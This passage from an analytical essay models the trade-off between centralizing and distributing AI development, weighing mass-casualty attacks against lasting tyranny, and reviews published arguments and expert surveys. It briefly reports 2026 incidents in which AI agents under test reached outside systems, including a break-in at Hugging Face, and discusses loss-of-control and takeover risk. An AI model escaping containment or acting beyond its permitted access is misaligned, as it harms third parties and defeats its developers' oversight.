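Oversight also has to lead to action. If evaluators have an 80% chance of noticing a plot, but the authorities then have only a 25% chance of stopping it, oversight prevents one plot in five. The chance of stopping a plot falls as the project becomes more powerful, and Hadshar and Davidson have the same worry about checks in general. One response is to give an outside body physical control over something the project needs, such as part of its computing power, before the project becomes strong enough to resist. That would make the evaluators' warnings harder to ignore, but whoever controlled the computing power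 could also use it to coerce the project.

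## When one danger feeds the other

The base case treats the two dangers as separate, but a terrorist attack could lead to a tyranny, and a central AI project could cause mass destruction. If either link is strong enough, one policy is better for everyone, whatever severity ratio they assign to the two dangers.

### From disorder to tyranny

Suppose distributed development carries a 20% chance of a large attack that society survives. It does less damage than a proliferation catastrophe but frightens the government into taking emergency powers. Suppose also that one such attack in five leads to emergency rule that becomes permanent and abusive. This adds four percentage points to the chance of tyranny under distributed development, which becomes 6%, the same as under centralization. The expected losses are now:

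- Distributed development: 0.10 × *C* + 0.06 × *T*
- Centralization: 0.04 × *C* + 0.06 × *T*

The expected loss from tyranny is the same with or without centralization, so centralization has the lower total expected loss for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is bad at all. Even an agent who considers tyranny a thousand times worse than a catastrophe should centralize.

This result assumes that centralization prevents every such attack. In the base case it prevents only six catastrophes in ten. If it also prevented only six in ten smaller attacks, the chance of a smaller attack would still be 8%. The next table shows the break-even ratio under each assumption.

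| Share of attacks that lead to permanent tyranny | Break-even ratio if centralization prevents all attacks | Break-even ratio if an 8% chance remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 20% | No limit | 3.75 |

A share below 20% can change the choice of an agent with a severity ratio of 2, who should centralize if the share is above 5% in the middle column or above about 8% in the last one.

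A central project might also make emergency rule more dangerous, because a leader with emergency powers would need to take over only one organization to control the strongest AI. If half of the attacks under centralization led to permanent tyranny, the remaining 8% chance of an attack would add four percentage points to the chance of tyranny under centralization too. Centralizing would then raise that chance from 6% to 10%, and the break-even ratio would again be 1.5.

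### What governments do after attacks

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. They found that more terrorist incidents make a government more likely to declare a state of emergency, and that declaring one generally leads to substantially more repression. Governments are less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expect voters to disapprove. In a book chapter with the same title, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) added the member states of the Organization of Islamic Countries and reported the same pattern.

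In both versions, countries already under a state of emergency are also more likely to suffer further attacks. This could create a cycle in which emergency rule fails to stop the violence and the violence justifies extending the emergency. But governments may declare emergencies when they expect more attacks, so the finding does not prove that emergency rule is useless.

How far the repression goes matters, because a government can mistreat suspects and still leave office when it loses an election. Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers (2010), in *Does terrorism threaten human rights?*, used data on 111 countries from 1982 to 2002 and found that terrorism "significantly, but not dramatically" reduces governments' respect for basic rights, such as freedom from torture, political imprisonment and extrajudicial killing. They found no effect on empowerment rights, which include free speech and political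 participation and which people need to remove a government.

*Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) did find an effect on political rights. It compared terrorism in 48 democracies between 1971 and 2007 with their later ratings from Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. More attacks, deaths and injuries were each associated with worse ratings a year later. When attacks rise from zero to 598 in a year, the highest number in the data, a country's estimated chance of the best political rights rating falls by 41 percentage points. Its chance of the second-best rating rises by almost exactly as much, and its chance of a rating of four or worse hardly changes. Hunter interprets these figures as showing that the freest democracies gained rights after attacks, but a lower chance of the best rating seems to mean the opposite. Either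 way, the typical result was a flawed democracy, far from tyranny.

Some countries have moved much further toward tyranny. Hunter describes Argentina, where 38 terrorist attacks killed 123 people in 1975 and the army seized power in March 1976, promising order. The regime that followed was extremely brutal, but it lasted only until 1983.

### From emergency to lasting rule

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) provides the best-known estimate of how emergencies affect democracy. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies are 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their earlier estimate, published in Good Authority as *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), was 59%. They also reported in that article that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in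 the collapse of democracy.

A state of emergency can raise the risk of democratic erosion by 75% and still leave it small. Suppose a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to erode in any year, and a 3.5% chance under a state of emergency. A three-year emergency then adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of erosion. If 86% of those declines end in collapse, and half of the collapses produce permanent, abusive rule, then about 2% of emergencies lead to a permanent tyranny that would not otherwise have happened. With that 2% share and no attacks under centralization, the break-even ratio is 1.7, and neither agent from the base case changes its choice.

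For one attack in five to end in permanent tyranny, an attack would have to be about ten times as dangerous to democracy as the emergencies in this rough calculation. That is possible, because an AI-assisted attack could kill far more people than any past terrorist attack, and the government responding to it would have AI for surveillance and policing. But the research on past emergencies doesn't establish that the danger would be that much greater.

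The calculation may overstate the effect of past emergencies, because leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney's example in Good Authority is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency let him rule by decree, but he might have tried to do much of this without it.

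The reason for declaring an emergency also seems to matter. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) separates emergencies by cause in data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Those declared over armed conflict or mass protest had a negative effect on democratic institutions, but those declared over terrorist attacks had no effect. This is the most direct evidence against the link from terrorism to tyranny, though the paper only summarizes the result and offers the details on request.

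In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found a decline after emergencies over domestic man-made events in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "man-made events" could include riots and attempted coups as well as terrorism. Peltz also found that governments were less likely to abuse emergencies if the country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate them. These safeguards could make disorder less likely to lead to tyranny without reducing access to AI.

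An engineered pandemic might affect politics more like a natural disaster does, especially if nobody could prove who released it. Research on natural disasters is also divided. Rydén and colleagues found short-term gains in free expression and civil society. But *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times as likely. It attributes this mainly to emergency measures that are hard to reverse.

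Public support can help emergency rule last. Zagré (2025) studied this in Burkina Faso, where soldiers carried out two coups in 2022 and justified both by the government's failure to stop jihadist attacks. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on luck, so Zagré compared public opinion in districts where attacks had succeeded and districts where they had failed. A successful attack raised support for military rule by one percentage point and lowered support for democracy by 0.91 points. Both effects faded after about three years.

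Nationwide support for military rule rose from 42% in 2012 to 70% in 2022, far more than one point. Zagré's method would miss most of any nationwide effect, because years of insurgency also frighten people in districts where attacks fail. *The Impact of Terrorism On Democratic Support in Africa*, a 2025 paper on several African countries, found that chronic terrorism undermines support for democracy most where liberal institutions are strong and development is low. Strong institutions may therefore restrain a government but do little to keep the public from abandoning democracy.

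Even an unpopular emergency can last if nothing forces it to end. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes this as an "exit problem," in which constitutions explain in detail how an emergency begins but often let governments renew it indefinitely. US presidents routinely renew emergencies, and Congress and the courts do little to stop them. Some changes also outlast the emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change to effectively end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019.

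But emergencies are common, and most do not end in tyranny. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* uses a data set of 853 declarations, of which it classes 115 as unlawful. If one in five had led to permanent, abusive rule, there would have been about 170 such tyrannies, almost one for every country. Many of these emergencies were probably minor, so they are weak evidence of what would follow a huge attack. But they do show that an estimate as high as one in five has to be justified by the size of the attack or by what AI adds to a government's power.

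### When the centre causes the catastrophe

A central AI project could also cause mass destruction. Thieves might steal its models, its own experiments might go wrong, or its government might use it to develop weapons. Only theft could lead to a proliferation catastrophe as defined here, but an agent who cares about the deaths and not who caused them should count all three together.

Suppose they add six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe under centralization and nothing under distributed development. The chance of catastrophe is then 10% under both policies, and the expected losses, without the added risk of tyranny after an attack, are:

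- Distributed development: 0.10 × *C* + 0.02 × *T*
- Centralization: 0.10 × *C* + 0.06 × *T*

Distributed development now has the lower expected loss for anyone who thinks tyranny is bad at all, even if they think a catastrophe is a thousand times worse. A smaller increase in catastrophe risk from the centre can also change some choices. Each point of added risk lowers the break-even ratio by 0.25, so two points lower it to 1, and an agent who thinks the two disasters are equally bad becomes indifferent between centralised and distributed development.

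Six points is a large addition, because separate companies can have accidents too. If five companies each had a 1% chance of causing an accidental catastrophe, the combined chance would be 4.9%. A central project with a 6% chance would be only 1.1 points worse, and the break-even ratio would be about 1.2. Similarly, the comparison should include only weapons programmes that centralization makes possible or more dangerous, since a government can also buy military AI from several competing firms.

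Secrecy is one reason to expect more danger from a centralised AI project. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish what had happened until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A secret AI project could hide its mistakes similarly. But it could also afford better safety staff and might run fewer dangerous experiments in total.

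The incidents of 2026 show that harm can begin inside a developer, without a thief or a malicious customer. AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems that year. OpenAI's case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. None was a catastrophe, and they are weak evidence about the chance of one. They also don't clearly favour either policy. A single project would mean that one organization, rather than four, had to keep its tests contained, but it might be testing a more powerful system.

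A tyranny established by the centre might also lead to further attacks. Lott, Croissant and Trinn (2023) studied 182 countries between 1970 and 2020 in *The Ambivalent Effect of Autocratization on Domestic Terrorism* and found that terrorism falls in the short to medium term when a democracy becomes less democratic but rises when an autocracy tightens its control. A government that centralizes AI to prevent terrorism might therefore reduce it at first but later face more people willing to attack. Whether those people could cause a catastrophe would depend on how well the centre kept AI away from them.

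### Loss of control as a third tail

If both original links are at full strength, each policy carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of tyranny. Every agent who minimizes expected loss is then indifferent between them, whatever their severity ratio, and any third danger that differs between the policies decides the choice.

The most important candidate is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. More projects mean more chances that one will build such a system, though this matters less if they all use similar methods and would make the same mistakes. The number of projects also affects how fast each one works, and a developer in a race has less time to make its systems safe.

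In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson consider how merging the Western AGI projects would affect such races. The merger would remove the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project could still compete with each other. The benefit might be small, because regulation could slow the race without a merger and because competition can also encourage safety. Competing companies have reasons to publish safety research to look responsible, and to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

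The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If American projects combined their computing power, they might progress faster and gain a longer lead. The United States could then slow down later, when its systems became dangerous, without falling behind. Racing early could therefore reduce racing during the most important period, between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

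Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons this might not work. China might respond by centralizing its own projects, possibly more efficiently. A single American project might be slowed by bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to disrupt the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down, even with a long lead.

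They conclude that the overall effect of centralizing on the chance of an AI takeover is unclear. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably intensify the race with China and would not significantly reduce the risk of takeover. They say they could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to compete or if the United States centralized unusually efficiently. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do, so others may care more about this part of the comparison.

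The next table adds loss of control to the original base case, without the two links. It shows the break-even ratio between tyranny and catastrophe if centralizing changes the chance of losing control by two percentage points.

| Loss of control compared with a catastrophe | Break-even ratio if centralizing lowers the risk by 2 points | Break-even ratio if centralizing raises it by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
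| Equally bad | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice as bad | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Three times as bad | 3.0 | 0 |

If losing control is twice as bad as a catastrophe, both agents from the base case should centralize if doing so lowers the risk of losing control, and should not if it raises that risk. Their choice no longer depends on their disagreement about tyranny, but on whether a single project would intensify the race. Hadshar and Davidson have only a best guess about that.

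More racing could also raise the chances of the other two dangers, a proliferation catastrophe and a tyranny, because a hurried developer has less time to protect its models from thieves or to check them for hidden loyalties.

### When severity weights matter

The same rule covers any number of tails. We subtract each tail's probability under centralization from its probability under distributed development, then multiply the difference by that tail's loss. If these products add up to more than zero, centralization has the lower expected loss.

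If none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive for any losses above zero, so centralization dominates distributed development in the decision-theoretic sense. If the signs are reversed, distributed development dominates. If one difference is positive and another is negative, neither policy dominates, because an agent who cares enough about the first tail should centralize and one who cares enough about the second should not.

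If each disaster is equally bad under both policies, the dominant policy is also the better choice for agents with the curved utility or extra weight on bad outcomes described earlier. For example, if tyranny is 6% likely under both policies and centralization lowers the chance of catastrophe, a more cautious agent has no reason to prefer distributed development. However, a 5% cap on the probability of tyranny would rule out both policies.

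Small changes in the assumptions can remove exact dominance. In the first example, if 19% of attacks led to permanent tyranny instead of 20%, the chance of tyranny under distributed development would be 5.8%, and an agent with a severity ratio above 30 would reject centralization. If the share stayed at 20% but tyrannies under centralization were 10% worse, perhaps because the rulers had stronger AI, the break-even ratio would be 10. Both agents from the base case would still centralize under either change. The agent who counts only permanent loss, and so has a ratio of 10, would centralize under the first change and be indifferent under the second.

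Severity weights can therefore change the choice only when each policy is better than the other on at least one tail. Even then, people with different weights may agree on a policy if it is much better on one tail and only slightly worse on the others.

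## What published arguments and surveys assume

Writers who argue about centralizing AI seldom put a probability on either danger. Caplan is a rare exception. He gives a 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government, but doesn't estimate how much any particular AI policy would add to it. Hardly any writers give a severity ratio. These writers' conclusions still depend on such judgements, which a reader can often infer by asking what a writer would have to believe for the conclusion to follow. Most of the disagreement is about the two probabilities.

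### Bostrom and his critics

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a useful technology, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and restraining states. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

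Bostrom takes this as a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that records them constantly, AI scans the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and armed officers intervene. Every state would have to take part, since one that stayed out might be enough for a disaster. This goes further than centralizing AI because it monitors everyone, but it involves the same trade-off between mass destruction and concentrated power.

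The size of the benefit depends on how likely the world is to be vulnerable. If the chance is 10% and such policing would prevent nine devastations in ten, it lowers the chance of devastation by nine percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 18 points, the break-even ratio would be 0.5, and only someone who thought tyranny less than half as bad as devastation should accept the policing. These numbers are invented, because Bostrom does not estimate the rise in tyranny. His definition of devastation includes the loss of 15% of the world's people, from which the world could probably recover, so it is harder to argue that tyranny is less than half as bad.

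Bostrom argues that the plan would reduce catastrophe risk, but he does not claim that it is desirable overall. He recognizes that better surveillance could make a despotic regime more secure, and that building the machinery of total control is risky even if nobody intends to abuse it. Because he does not weigh these dangers against the reduction in catastrophe risk, his argument does not imply a severity ratio. It also does not depend on any special aversion to risk, since a small chance of a huge loss already adds a lot to an expected loss.

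Critics of the plan dispute both of its probabilities. They argue that new technologies include antidotes as well as dangers. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could also defeat a bioterrorist, and rules that slow dangerous research often slow the antidotes too. Suppose ten inventions remain, including one danger and its antidote, and they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the danger comes first half the time. If they arrive five at a time, the danger comes in an earlier batch than the antidote only 28% of the time. Faster progress therefore helps if the antidote works as soon as someone invents it, but a vaccine that exists in only one laboratory does not yet protect a city.

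The critics also think a world government would be dangerous. It would need overwhelming force to put down revolts and would have reason to look for new weapons. States have come closer than anyone else to devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. If the critics are right on both points, the plan adds to the risk of tyranny without lowering the risk of catastrophe, and one can reject it without a severity ratio. They do accept that modest oversight of a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, has been useful.

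### Four cases against central control

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposed a proposal to license developing the strongest models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee has to restrict people to a narrow service based on the model, while the developer's staff keep the far more powerful full version. Everyone who wants power would then try to get access to such a model by stealing a copy, training one for about $100 million, or rising to a senior position in a company that has one or in the licensing office.

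Howard expects these efforts to succeed because weights are easy to copy and people could train a model together on their gaming computers. In the decision model, he assumes that centralization hardly lowers the chance of catastrophe and may raise it, because the rest of society would lack the AI it needed to defend itself. He also expects a large rise in the danger from concentrated power, and writes of groups that could become stronger than any state. These claims are enough to reject centralization at any severity ratio. He is also wary of doing harm by intervening. He would avoid irreversible steps, and he fears that the surveillance needed to enforce licensing could make even violent revolt useless.

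Howard's two predictions are in tension. If the weights leak to everyone, no small group can keep a monopoly, and if they don't leak, licensing does keep them from many dangerous people. His argument is strongest if thieves and rich organizations have the full models but law-abiding people do not. That is quite possible, since a hospital is unlikely to run stolen software, but Howard does not show that leaks would stop there. His advice not to hurry also relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, which looks much too confident after the releases of 2026.

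Hadshar and Davidson are less sure of their conclusion. The firmest claim in their Forethought paper is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that a single Western project would be bad, as much because the benefit would be small as because the harm would be large. They expect the US government to be able and willing to make several projects secure enough to prevent proliferation, so they think merging them would add little safety. They also count harms other than dictatorship, because concentrated power could leave most people with less influence over the future even if nobody staged a coup.

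Suppose that merging lowered the chance of catastrophe by one point and raised the chance of tyranny by four. The break-even ratio would be 0.25, so even someone who thought tyranny only a third as bad as catastrophe would oppose the merger. These figures are inferred from the wording of Hadshar and Davidson, who gave none and wrote that they "haven't modeled it out". They refer to the "probability-weighted impacts" of each danger, which suggests that they compare expected losses without giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

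Hadshar and Davidson name several ways they could be wrong, and the most important for proliferation is security. A critic could say that the secrets of five projects are only as safe as the weakest project. If each project had an independent 5% chance of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. A merged project with the same 5% chance would lower the risk by 18 points, although it would also be a more tempting target. Someone who accepts this criticism could favour a merger and still agree with Hadshar and Davidson about how bad a dictatorship would be.

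Their estimate that misaligned AI carries less than a 10% risk of catastrophe matters in a similar way. If centralizing removed a fifth of that risk, it would lower the risk by less than two percentage points on their estimate, but by six for someone who puts the risk at 30%. However, they doubt that centralizing would reduce the risk significantly.

The other two cases concern the restricted releases of 2026. The Stimson Center's article assumes that restrictions give defenders only months, and that defenders are wasting them. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the main federal agency for civilian cyber defence. The article favours faster patching and sturdier systems, which would reduce the damage from an attack and so raise the severity ratio in the decision model. If better defences halved the loss from a catastrophe, an agent's ratio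 would rise from 1 to 2, and the agent would no longer centralize in the base case. However, the article is mostly about cyberattacks, and patching does nothing against a pathogen.

The article criticizes concentrated power for weakening accountability, not for risking permanent tyranny, so it implies no ratio between the severity of tyranny and that of a proliferation catastrophe. In the decision model, lost accountability is a moderate loss that lasting restrictions would make very likely. The article can therefore accept a temporary restriction on Mythos, because a moderate loss that ends after a few months may be worth the time gained to repair critical systems.

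In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that AI could help people develop biological weapons and says that the instinct to centralize access can seem reasonable. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may do research on the strongest systems. He proposes a research commons, a publicly and charitably funded institution with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He expects them to find mistakes that secretive companies would miss, so he assumes that wider participation lowers the risk of both catastrophe and tyranny. He gives no figures for this and does not compare how severe the two outcomes would be.

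Konwinski rejects openness "at all costs" but does not say whether the commons would publish its weights, and the case for the commons depends heavily on that. If it guarded them well, it would be one more holder. With eight holders who each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a ninth would raise the total chance from 3.9% to 4.4%. An agent with a severity ratio of 1 should accept this increase if the commons lowered the chance of tyranny by at least half a percentage point, and an agent with a ratio of 2 should accept it for at least a quarter of a point. If the commons published its weights, anyone could become a holder, and the chance of catastrophe could rise far more.

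### Whether people could live well under a monopoly

All these writers treat concentrated power as a danger. A LessWrong post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, asks whether it has to be one, and a commenter replies that it does. The exchange is useful because the two argue directly about how rulers would behave, which most writers on the subject leave unstated.

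Felix, who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to make some weapons cheap and almost impossible to defend against. With these "offense-dominant" weapons, an attacker can concentrate on one weak point, or release two pandemics at once, while defenders have to prepare for every possibility. Good monitoring might stop an ordinary pathogen but fail against mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. The threat of retaliation restrains a few nuclear powers, but Felix thinks it breaks down as the number of armed actors grows.

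Felix therefore sees no reasonable alternative to a monopoly, probably one shared by the American and Chinese governments. They would stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They would also remove AI's dangerous abilities before letting the public use it, so a person could ask for a new medicine but not for a bioweapon.

Felix then argues that most people might be fine under this arrangement. AI would produce so much wealth that the rulers could give everyone a very good life with only a tiny share of it. Most people are at least a little altruistic, and only a few generous rulers would be needed to pay for this. The other rulers could not easily remove them, because a generous ruler armed with offense-dominant weapons could threaten to retaliate, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States. Felix adds that inequality does no harm in itself if the people at the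 bottom live comfortably.

The commenter rejects almost every step, arguing that people also enjoy having power over others and that many feel this urge much more strongly than altruism. Rulers with no reason to fear their subjects would therefore mostly abuse them, with "a little altruism here and there". The commenter thinks North Korea shows the opposite of what Felix wants, because its weapons protect the regime from foreigners while its citizens have no means of threatening it.

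The commenter also argues that ordinary people gained political power because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, which forced rulers to take peasants seriously. Ordinary people had always been economically valuable, but that alone only made them worth exploiting. The commenter therefore favors cheap offensive weapons, since they let the weak hurt the strong. The commenter says a terrorist cell could never defeat the strongest states with such weapons, because biological weapons are slow and one swarm of drones can stop another.

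In the decision model's terms, Felix expects centralization to greatly lower the chance of catastrophe and only slightly raise the chance of abusive rule. The commenter expects a small drop in the chance of catastrophe and a large rise in the chance of abusive rule. Neither gives a severity ratio, but Felix describes weapons that threaten all of civilization and a monopoly that is probably tolerable, which suggests a ratio below 1. The commenter thinks the strongest states would survive any attack but people under a monopoly would face "total subjugation", which suggests a ratio above 1. Much of the difference between these ratios also comes from predictions about how many people the weapons would kill and how rulers would treat their subjects.

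Very little of the dispute is plainly about values. Felix's clearest moral claim is that inequality is not bad in itself. The commenter replies by predicting that the rich will turn their money into power and the poor will not stay comfortable, rather than by arguing that inequality would be bad even if they did. The commenter does call the distribution of power the most important variable, but the reason given is that powerless people get exploited.

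Disagreement about how rulers would behave can easily look like disagreement about values. Suppose both writers agreed that centralization would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 points and raise the chance of permanent rule by a small group by 60 points, and that such rule is as bad as a catastrophe if it is abusive and harmless otherwise. If Felix expected abuse in 20% of cases, the chance of abusive rule would rise by 12 points and the break-even ratio would be 2.5. If the commenter expected abuse in 80% of cases, that chance would rise by 48 points and the break-even ratio would be about 0.6. Their shared severity ratio of 1 is below Felix's break-even ratio and above the commenter's, so Felix should centralize and the commenter should refuse.

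If both of them called any permanent rule by a small group "tyranny", abusive or not, they would agree that centralization raised the probability of tyranny by 60 percentage points, which gives a break-even ratio of 0.5. But Felix would rate tyranny as 0.2 times as bad as a catastrophe on average, and the commenter would rate it as 0.8 times as bad. Their choices would be the same as before, but their values would appear to differ fourfold. Defining tyranny as abusive rule avoids this confusion.

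Felix's case for generosity is stronger for a committee than for a dictator. If each ruler has an independent 10% chance of being generous enough to protect everyone, the chance of having at least one such ruler rises from 10% with a dictator to 41% with five rulers and 72% with 12. But by the same arithmetic, if one ruler in ten would abuse people and no colleague could stop it, a larger committee makes abuse more likely. The outcome therefore depends on whether a generous ruler can restrain a cruel one. Felix argues that they can, by threatening each other with weapons of mass destruction, but this brings back some of the danger the monopoly was supposed to remove. By Felix's own reasoning, deterrence gets weaker with every additional person who has such weapons.

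The commenter's argument also has a gap, because a gun can be aimed at one knight, but an engineered pathogen would kill the peasants too. A weapon gives its owner political influence only if using it, or threatening to use it, hurts the powerful more than everyone else. If AI makes indiscriminate weapons cheap, ordinary people might gain very little influence while facing a much greater chance of mass death.

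Poor dictatorships like North Korea are weak evidence about rulers for whom generosity would require almost no sacrifice. Oil-rich monarchies are a closer comparison, since their rulers depend less on their subjects' work. Several in the Gulf have given their citizens generous benefits while allowing little dissent and treating migrant workers much worse. That record partly supports Felix on comfort and the commenter on abuse. But these rulers still have to worry about foreign opinion, revolts and rival powers, so their record may make permanent rulers look kinder than they would be.

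Felix also opposes distributing superintelligence without "a guarantee" that nobody could use it to build such weapons. In effect, this caps the acceptable risk of catastrophe close to zero. Felix asks for no similar guarantee against abusive rule, and a person who demanded both guarantees would have to reject the monopoly too.

The next table compares the assumptions behind these arguments, with inferences in italics.

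| Argument | Change in catastrophe risk from centralizing | Change in tyranny risk | Severity ratio | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Large fall if the world is vulnerable | Some rise | Left open | *Expected loss* |
| Howard | Little or no fall, perhaps a rise | Large rise | *Not needed* | Avoid irreversible steps |
| Forethought | *Small fall* | Rise of uncertain size | *Not needed if the fall is small enough* | *Expected loss* |
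| Stimson Center | Brief fall | *Mostly milder harms* | *None implied* | *Accepts short restrictions* |
| Konwinski | *Little fall, since fewer people look for errors* | Some rise | *None implied* | *None implied* |
| Felix's post | Large fall | *Small rise* | *Below 1* | Near-zero cap on catastrophe |
| Reply to Felix | *Small fall* | Large rise | *Above 1* | *None implied* |

### What surveys have asked

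The main expert surveys did not include the questions that the decision model requires, so they cannot show whether experts disagree as these writers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 73% thought that authoritarian misuse of AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 86% for misinformation such as deepfakes and 71% for greater economic inequality.

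A rating of concern mixes probability with severity, so a researcher could be extremely concerned about something mild but almost certain, or about something terrible but unlikely. Authoritarian misuse also includes what existing governments do with AI today, which need not be permanent. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to something close to an extreme outcome, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. But that question does not separate a terrorist's attack from an AI system acting on its own, and losing control to AI is different from losing it to a tyrant.

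*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries completed three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in the centralization of power.

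| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, current practices (95% range) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, practical safeguards | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts naming it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The two dangers score almost the same on every measure, and the ranges for catastrophic harm overlap so much that their order means little. Both categories are also broader than the tails in the decision model, since the first includes weapons that states build and the second includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, gave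 chances of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Saeri and colleagues did ask for a probability at each level of severity, which is much better than asking about concern. But their scale, adapted from existing frameworks for classifying AI harms, puts authoritarian lock-in on the same top level as more than a million deaths, which in effect sets the severity ratio near 1 before anyone answers. They acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If harm is proportional to deaths, lock-in would then be 100 times as bad as a catastrophe that killed a million people, and the severity ratio would far exceed the base case's break-even ratio.

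The study also estimates levels of risk, while the choice about centralization depends on how those risks would change. The closest evidence it offers is the effect of practical safeguards, which lowered the estimates by nine points for weapons and seven for power. A single policy that achieved both reductions would be better for everyone, whatever their severity ratio. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the safeguards brief, and they warn that experts may have imagined different policies. Someone rating weapons could have imagined licensing, and someone rating power could have imagined competition law, which might work against licensing.

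Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 to choose the main danger of the next ten years. Of these, 39 (37.9%) chose malicious use, which included disinformation, and 29 (28.2%) chose structural effects such as concentrated power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size. A choice of "main danger" also again mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be.

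### A test for a disagreement

Two people who disagree about centralization can find out why by fixing the probabilities and comparing their choices. They should first agree what counts as a catastrophe and as permanent tyranny, so that predictions about rulers' conduct go into the probabilities. Each can then give a severity ratio by answering the question "How many extra percentage points of catastrophe risk would you accept to avoid one point of tyranny risk?" Someone who would accept up to two has a ratio of 2. They then work out which policy each ratio favours, using the same probabilities.

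Suppose the agent with a ratio of 1 expects centralization to lower the chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by two, while the agent with a ratio of 2 expects a fall of two points and a rise of eight. They make opposite choices because their forecasts differ, and each would make the same choice with the other's ratio.

| Probabilities used | Break-even ratio | Choice with a ratio of 1 | Choice with a ratio of 2 |
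|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's | 4 | Centralize | Centralize |
| Base case | 1.5 | Centralize | Do not centralize |
| Second agent's | 0.25 | Do not centralize | Do not centralize |

If either agent accepted the other's probabilities, they would agree. Their dispute is therefore about what centralization would do, and evidence about attackers and rulers could settle it. But the middle row shows that the result of the test depends on which probabilities they fix. If research brought both agents to the base case, they would still disagree, but because of their values. It is best to run the test with each agent's own probabilities and with a compromise between them.

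If the two still choose differently with the same probabilities and severity ratio, one of them may be giving extra weight to bad outcomes, applying a cap, or refusing on principle to help build a system that a tyrant could use.

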